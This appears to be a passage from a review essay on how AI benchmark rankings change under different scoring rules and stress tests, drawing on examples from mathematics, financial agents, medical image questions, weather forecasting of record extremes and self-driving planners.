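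They are less willing to accept that users should pick the benchmark closest to their own work. They argue that no benchmark matches an application exactly, and that even tests of the same skill gave conflicting results for models as released. This is a good reason not to rely on one mathematics test, but it supports testing released models on several samples of the intended work at least as much as it supports measuring the models' potential.

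### Preparing models without a training set

Many newer benchmarks come with no training examples, and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, address the lack of examples with a method that has two stages:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, and the program rewards correct attempts. This teaches the model the format of the task.
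2. The model answers the benchmark's own questions several times each, without seeing the correct answers. The program treats the most common answer to each question as correct and rewards the model for giving it.

After this preparation, models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much more closely. The method was also less sensitive than ordinary fine-tuning to the choice of practice material. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, changing the single practice question changed the score by less than a point, while changing the dataset for ordinary fine-tuning changed it by more than 16 points.

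Wang and Heckel checked whether letting models practise on the test questions, without the answers, amounts to cheating. They let models practise on half the questions, then compared their scores on the two halves. The scores were almost the same, so the models had not merely adapted to the particular questions they had seen.

Other teams had fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematical reasoning, with reported scores averaging 27 points above the base model's. After Wang and Heckel put every model through the two stages, the gap nearly vanished, although a version that had learned from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. They infer that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

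That may be right, but the two stages are a form of reinforcement learning on mathematics, which several of the other teams had also used to train their models. The result could equally mean that this training is useful and that a small amount of it is enough. Either way, the 27 points still matter to someone choosing between the models as released.

### Does the rule for combining scores matter?

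An evaluator who keeps the models and tests fixed can still change the winner by combining the scores differently. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, a position paper by Gilda and Gilda (2026), criticises the average for hiding a model's worst result. Their example is a system that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. The average is 0.79, but a weakest-link rule would give it 0.41:

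$$S_{\min}(f) = \min_k s_k(f)$$

Gilda and Gilda applied both rules to two of Stanford's HELM leaderboards. On HELM Capabilities, with 22 models and five scenarios, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth place to 12th because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a test of difficult mathematics. The top fives under the two rules still shared four models. On HELM Lite, with 54 models and ten scenarios, the top fives shared none, even though Spearman's rho between the full rankings was 0.89.

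The HELM Lite result is less informative about weak models than it seems, because the weakest-link ranking is probably close to a ranking by translation score. One of the ten scenarios is translation, scored by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. Good translations often score far below 1 because a sentence can be translated in many ways. Gilda and Gilda report 0.26 for translation, compared with 0.97 for the top model on a question-answering test. With scores on such different scales, a model's lowest score will often be its translation score. Dividing each score by the best score on that scenario would be a simple first correction.

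The weakest-link rule also probably doesn't suit these scenarios. Gilda and Gilda recommend it when failure in one respect undermines the others, as when a fluent answer is false, but poor results on competition mathematics don't make a model's summaries worse. Gilda and Gilda don't insist on using the minimum in every case. Their main demand, that leaderboards state which rule they use and why, is easier to accept than the weakest-link ranking itself.

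The ranking was much more stable in *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use data tools to answer financial questions. The team scored 13 models on 800 tasks with nine metrics, such as whether the agent chose the right tools and whether its final answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of 0.788, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.750 and GPT-5.4 at 0.737. The team then dropped each metric in turn, rebalanced the groups of metrics, and replaced the average with the median. Kendall's tau with the original ranking never fell below 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed places each time, and the top three were always the same.

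Ranking each model by its lowest score, a rule Cao and colleagues didn't try, keeps the same three models at the top when applied to their published scores. But it puts GPT-5.4 first, at 0.578, with the two Claude models tied at 0.530. The Claude models score lowest on correct final answers, where GPT-5.4 does best.

The order stays the same under the other rules because Claude Opus beats GPT-5.4 on seven of the nine metrics, and each of those rules spreads its weight over several metrics. Dropping one metric removes only a ninth of the total weight. GPT-5.4 would draw level only if the correctness of final answers counted for about 48% of the score, instead of 11%, with the other eight metrics sharing the rest equally. The weakest-link rule, by contrast, puts all the weight on each model's worst metric. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell so far on HELM Capabilities because this rule counted only its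 one very poor result, not its strong ones.

A weight of 48% is plausible, since an investment firm might care about little except whether the final answer is right. Such a firm would have good reason to prefer GPT-5.4. When the team replaced the original judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 still scored highest for correct answers, so that lead doesn't depend on a single judge.

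Trying different rules can't reveal a bias shared by several metrics. Cao and colleagues compared every agent's work with reference solutions they had selected from attempts by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Financial experts reviewed these solutions and had the problematic ones revised, but a model could still gain points for choosing the same tools as a solution it had written. Claude Opus 4.6 finished first, GPT-5.4 third and Gemini 3.1 Pro fourth.

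## Does scenario testing change the verdict in medicine, weather forecasting and driving?

In medicine, scenario tests have mostly lowered trust in the scores, while the same few models stayed on top. In weather forecasting, AI models had the lowest average error but did worse than a physics-based model on record-breaking weather, until researchers changed how they measured the error. In driving, the most common test was a poor guide to which system drives best.

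### Medical questions with the images removed

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, stress-tested six models on medical questions that come with images. The usual score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions, each with a short description of a patient and one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. The team took most of its questions from collections based on two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA, and ran five scored tests:

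1. Remove the images from all the questions.
2. Remove the images from 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them.
3. Shuffle the order of the answers to those 175 questions.
4. Replace one to four of the wrong answers with irrelevant ones from other questions, or replace one with "Unknown".
5. On 40 questions, swap the image for one that fits a wrong answer, so that this answer becomes the right one.

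The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, got only 33% on NEJM.

| Model | NEJM | NEJM, no images | 175 questions | 175 questions, no images | 40 questions | 40 questions, swapped images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
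| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 | 71.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 | 36.7 | 41.7 |

Random guessing would get 20% of the 175 questions right. GPT-5 got 37.7% without seeing the images, with a standard error of under 4 points, so luck doesn't explain the difference. In the fourth test, where all four wrong answers came from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20.0%, so it had probably been relying on the familiar set of answers. Many of these questions are online, and a model may have seen them in training.

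The fourth test is also good evidence that the models use the images. GPT-5 got 90.9% right when it had the image and the four wrong answers were irrelevant.

Some of the other results are weaker than the paper suggests. When there was no image, shuffling the answers left o4-mini's accuracy unchanged and lowered no model's score by more than 11 of the 175 questions, although Gu and colleagues report that every model's accuracy fell. They also treat the drop after the image swap as a failure to revise an answer when the evidence changes, but GPT-5 still chose the newly correct answer about half the time, far more often than chance. If GPT-5 had seen the original images in training, its 83% accuracy before the swap was already too high.

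These tests barely changed the ranking. In every test that included an image, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top three places in some order, usually a few points apart. Gu and colleagues themselves say that newer models still do better under stress.

Changing the task made more difference. In an appendix, the team compared models at writing reports on chest X-rays. GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on all five measures of report quality, and MedVERSA, a specialised medical model, was far ahead of both. A hospital that wanted draft reports would have learned more from this table than from the multiple-choice scores.

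The team also averaged the five tests into a robustness score, but two of the tests penalise opposite results. The first counts any accuracy lost without the image as fragility, while the second counts accuracy kept without it. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want. On the published figures, it still comes out more fragile than GPT-5 on the first test (0.12 against 0.07).

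### What do the medical benchmarks test?

Gu and colleagues also had three board-certified clinicians rate six benchmarks from 1 to 3 on ten features, five about reasoning and five about images. The clinicians agreed most on whether a question was solvable from the text alone (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement) and least on how much visual detail it required (0.67).

- NEJM questions require both difficult reasoning and close reading of the image.
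- JAMA questions require reasoning, but the text is usually enough.
- VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA and MIMIC-CXR depend on the image but require little reasoning.
- OmniMedVQA requires little of either.

The ratings fit the first stress test well, in which o3 lost 13.9 points on NEJM without images but only 2.1 on JAMA. A high JAMA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan, and an average over all six benchmarks would be hard to interpret.

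### Later models and a cleaned benchmark

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) reported similar results for newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without images. Some of this retained accuracy comes from guessing. VQA-RAD's questions in this study had yes-or-no answers, so guessing at random would get 50% right, which is 71% of the accuracy of a model that scores 70% with images.

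They took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, as well as radiologists. Ranking first on that benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

To get a fairer ranking, the team removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without seeing the image. The table gives accuracy before and after the removal.

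| Benchmark | Questions left | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 81.0 → 72.8 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | 514 of 2,000 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 68.8 → 23.2 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 |

Second and third place swapped on two of the benchmarks, but the final gap was about two points or less each time, which could easily be chance. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three, and its lead over GPT-5.1 changed by at most about a point.

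The removal rate exaggerates how many questions were faulty. If three models guessed independently among five answers, at least one would be right on about 49% of sound questions (1 − 0.8³). The filter also causes part of the drop in scores afterwards, because it keeps only questions that every model has already got wrong once.

The greater worry for a hospital is that a model may describe an image that failed to upload, which an accuracy score doesn't reveal. Without instructions about missing images, the models described images that didn't exist in more than 60% of cases on average. When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from non-existent scans and photographs, it often named serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma.

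### Record-breaking weather

The usual score for a weather model is root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and observation, calculated over the globe for a year. AI models learn from past weather, and the standard comparison for them is HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that solves equations for the atmosphere.

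Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and a Shanghai team's FuXi. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a place went beyond anything seen there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, although a single heatwave could produce thousands of records.

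Across all 2020 weather, the AI models mostly had lower errors than HRES, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three AI models at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew as records were broken by wider margins. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

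Scoring forecasts by squared error is another possible explanation. Suppose the record is 38°C, and tomorrow has a 90% chance of reaching 30°C and a 10% chance of reaching 40°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 31°C, which is 9 degrees too low if the record is broken. A forecast of 40°C would be exactly right in that case, but its expected squared error would be 90 instead of 9.

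AI models trained on squared error learn to forecast close to the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES produces one physically possible outcome, which is sometimes extreme. Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days therefore favours HRES, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. To address this, Zhang and colleagues ran a second comparison on cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still did better, though this comparison included far fewer cases.

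### Misses and false alarms

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then tested this explanation directly in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, running four models on the same records from 2022 and changing only the measure of error. HRES was generally best when scored only on cases where a record was broken, but worst at longer lead times when scored on a squared error that also counts false alarms.

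Their published rates make it possible to work out what each model would do for every 1,000 heat records that occurred:

| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora (a newer AI model) | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES misses 263 fewer heat records than Aurora but raises 878 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed record does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. A health service that opens cooling centres might well judge a miss to be that much worse, but a business that shuts down for every warning might not. For cold and wind records, the threshold is about 2.

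The measure that ranked HRES last uses nearly the opposite weighting. For errors of equal size on either side of the record, it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss, which is odd for an early-warning system.

A forecaster could also correct for an AI model's tendency to underpredict extremes. If GraphCast tends to predict 37°C before days that reach 39°C, a forecaster who knows this can issue a warning at 37°C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of correction for every model before scoring it. After the correction, the ranking on data from 2020 stayed much the same from ordinary weather up to records, and GraphCast beat HRES on every kind of record tested.

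The correction used the same data as the scoring, so the corrected score measures how much information a forecast contains, not how well it would have worked at the time. The result was also less one-sided on the 2022 records, where the same method put HRES ahead at short lead times.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

The AI models in these studies each produce a single forecast. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who did not take part in the April study, told Carbon Brief that they belong to an older generation (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, and the share of those forecasts that exceeds the record gives the probability of breaking it.

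*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's ensemble on heat in 2022. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 23% lower than ECMWF's for the hottest tenth of temperatures and 24% lower for records. WeatherGen's was 16% and 21% lower. Both AI models therefore still beat ECMWF's ensemble in the harder scenario, record heat, and WeatherGen's lead grew.

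The AI ensembles also completely missed fewer records. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to 9–16%, but partly by making the ensemble forecast too many records. The corrected ensemble's Brier score was still worse than the AI models'.

The result depends on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again scored better, by 10% for WeatherNext 2 and 7% for WeatherGen.

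This evidence covers only heat and only one year. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues noted that earlier AI models predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than HRES but did worse on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave.

### Driving on a recording and driving in a simulator

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car goes next. In an open-loop test, the planner produces a path for the next few seconds of a recorded drive, and the evaluator usually measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so its earlier decisions affect the situations it has to handle later.

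Distance from the human driver's path can be misleading even over a few seconds. If the human overtakes a parked lorry and the planner waits behind it, the distance is large even though both choices are safe. But a path only half a metre from the human's might hit a cyclist.

Errors can also build up. Suppose two planners each add 5 cm of error at every step. One corrects 30% of its existing error each time, and the other makes it 30% worse:

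$$e_{t+1} = 0.7\,e_t + 5 \qquad \text{or} \qquad e_{t+1} = 1.3\,e_t + 5$$

An open-loop test puts the car back on the human's path before each step, so both planners score an error of 5 cm. Without those resets, the first planner's car is 16 cm off course after ten steps and the second's is 2.1 metres off.

In 2023 results on nuPlan, a driving benchmark with both open-loop and closed-loop tests, the type of planner that did best depended on the test. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat all the leading learned planners in closed loop. The benchmark's own paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), reports that learned planners did best in open loop and a rule-based planner did best in closed loop. It also warns that the simulated traffic followed rules similar to the winning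 rule-based planner's, which may have helped that planner.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for newer planners. For seven of these planners, it reports a rank correlation of -0.36 between distance from the human's path and closed-loop score, although the figures in its table give -0.14. If distance were a useful test, the correlation would be close to -1, since a smaller distance should go with better driving. UniAD had the smallest distance of the seven and the second-worst closed-loop score.

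### A better open-loop score

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, simulates each planned path for four seconds and checks it for safety and progress. Its score is

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

where NC means that the car causes no collision and DAC that it stays on the drivable surface. TTC measures whether it keeps enough time to avoid a crash, C is comfort and EP is progress along the route. A crash reduces the whole score, however smooth the ride.

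Wang and colleagues compared this with Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short simulated routes. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 42 out of 100.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Rank | Bench2Drive score | Rank |
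|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.0 | 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.2 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.8 | 5 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.2 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.9 | 4 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.7 | 6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 60.0 | 7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.8 | 8 |

Across eight planners, the rank correlation between NAVSIM and closed-loop scores is 0.90. For so few planners, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.98, so the two rankings do agree, but the true correlation may be much lower. The gaps between planners change more than their order. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2 are 0.4 points apart on NAVSIM and 22 points apart in closed loop.

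Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive penalises driving too slowly, but their own data make this doubtful. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, yet both ranked above it on Bench2Drive. According to the paper, the version of the Bench2Drive score used in this comparison also excludes slow driving, which is reported separately.

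*iPad* (2025) reports tests of 20 training checkpoints from each of two versions of the same planner. Checkpoints that scored higher for progress in open-loop tests drove better in closed loop, but those that scored higher for avoiding collisions drove worse. The researchers suspect this is because the recorded traffic couldn't react to the car.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests of five planners largely agreed in *DriveE2E* (2025), even though the open-loop score was plain distance. AD-MLP, which plans without any view of the road, was worst in both, while UniAD and VAD did well in both. Researchers had earlier found that on nuScenes, an older and widely used set of recordings, a simple network given only the car's speed and acceleration could match the best open-loop results. *DriveE2E* suggests that its more varied drives explain the difference, since predicting that the car will continue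 as before works well on a straight road but not at a busy junction.

Closed-loop scores have weaknesses too. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that they depend on the simulator, on the program that turns a path into steering and braking, and on chance events along the route. It recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in a simulator that reacts to the car.

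### Which features of a task go with a changed verdict?

Shortcuts in the data inflated the medical scores without changing the leader, probably because all the large models could use the same shortcuts. Shortcuts are more likely to change the ranking when one model depends on them much more than the others do. The text-only model that came first on chest X-rays and the driving network that needed only speed and acceleration are extreme examples. The chest X-rays that OODSelect picked out, on which higher-ranked models did worse, may be a milder example.

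In weather forecasting, testing on rare and damaging events changed the ranking when one system predicted them much more readily than the other. The winner then depended on how harmful a miss was compared with a false alarm. When both sides issued probabilities, the AI models led on ordinary and record heat, at least when scored against ECMWF's own data and weather-station measurements, so rarity alone was not enough to change the ranking.

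The effect of feedback between a decision and what happens next is harder to isolate. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that open-loop and closed-loop scores agreed better when the simulated drive lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, which suggests that errors building up over time are part of the problem. Making the other vehicles react had little effect on the agreement. But NAVSIM's own score ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive, even though it involves almost no feedback. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore probably came from scoring planners by their distance from a human's path, and a better open-loop score can fix that without a full simulator.
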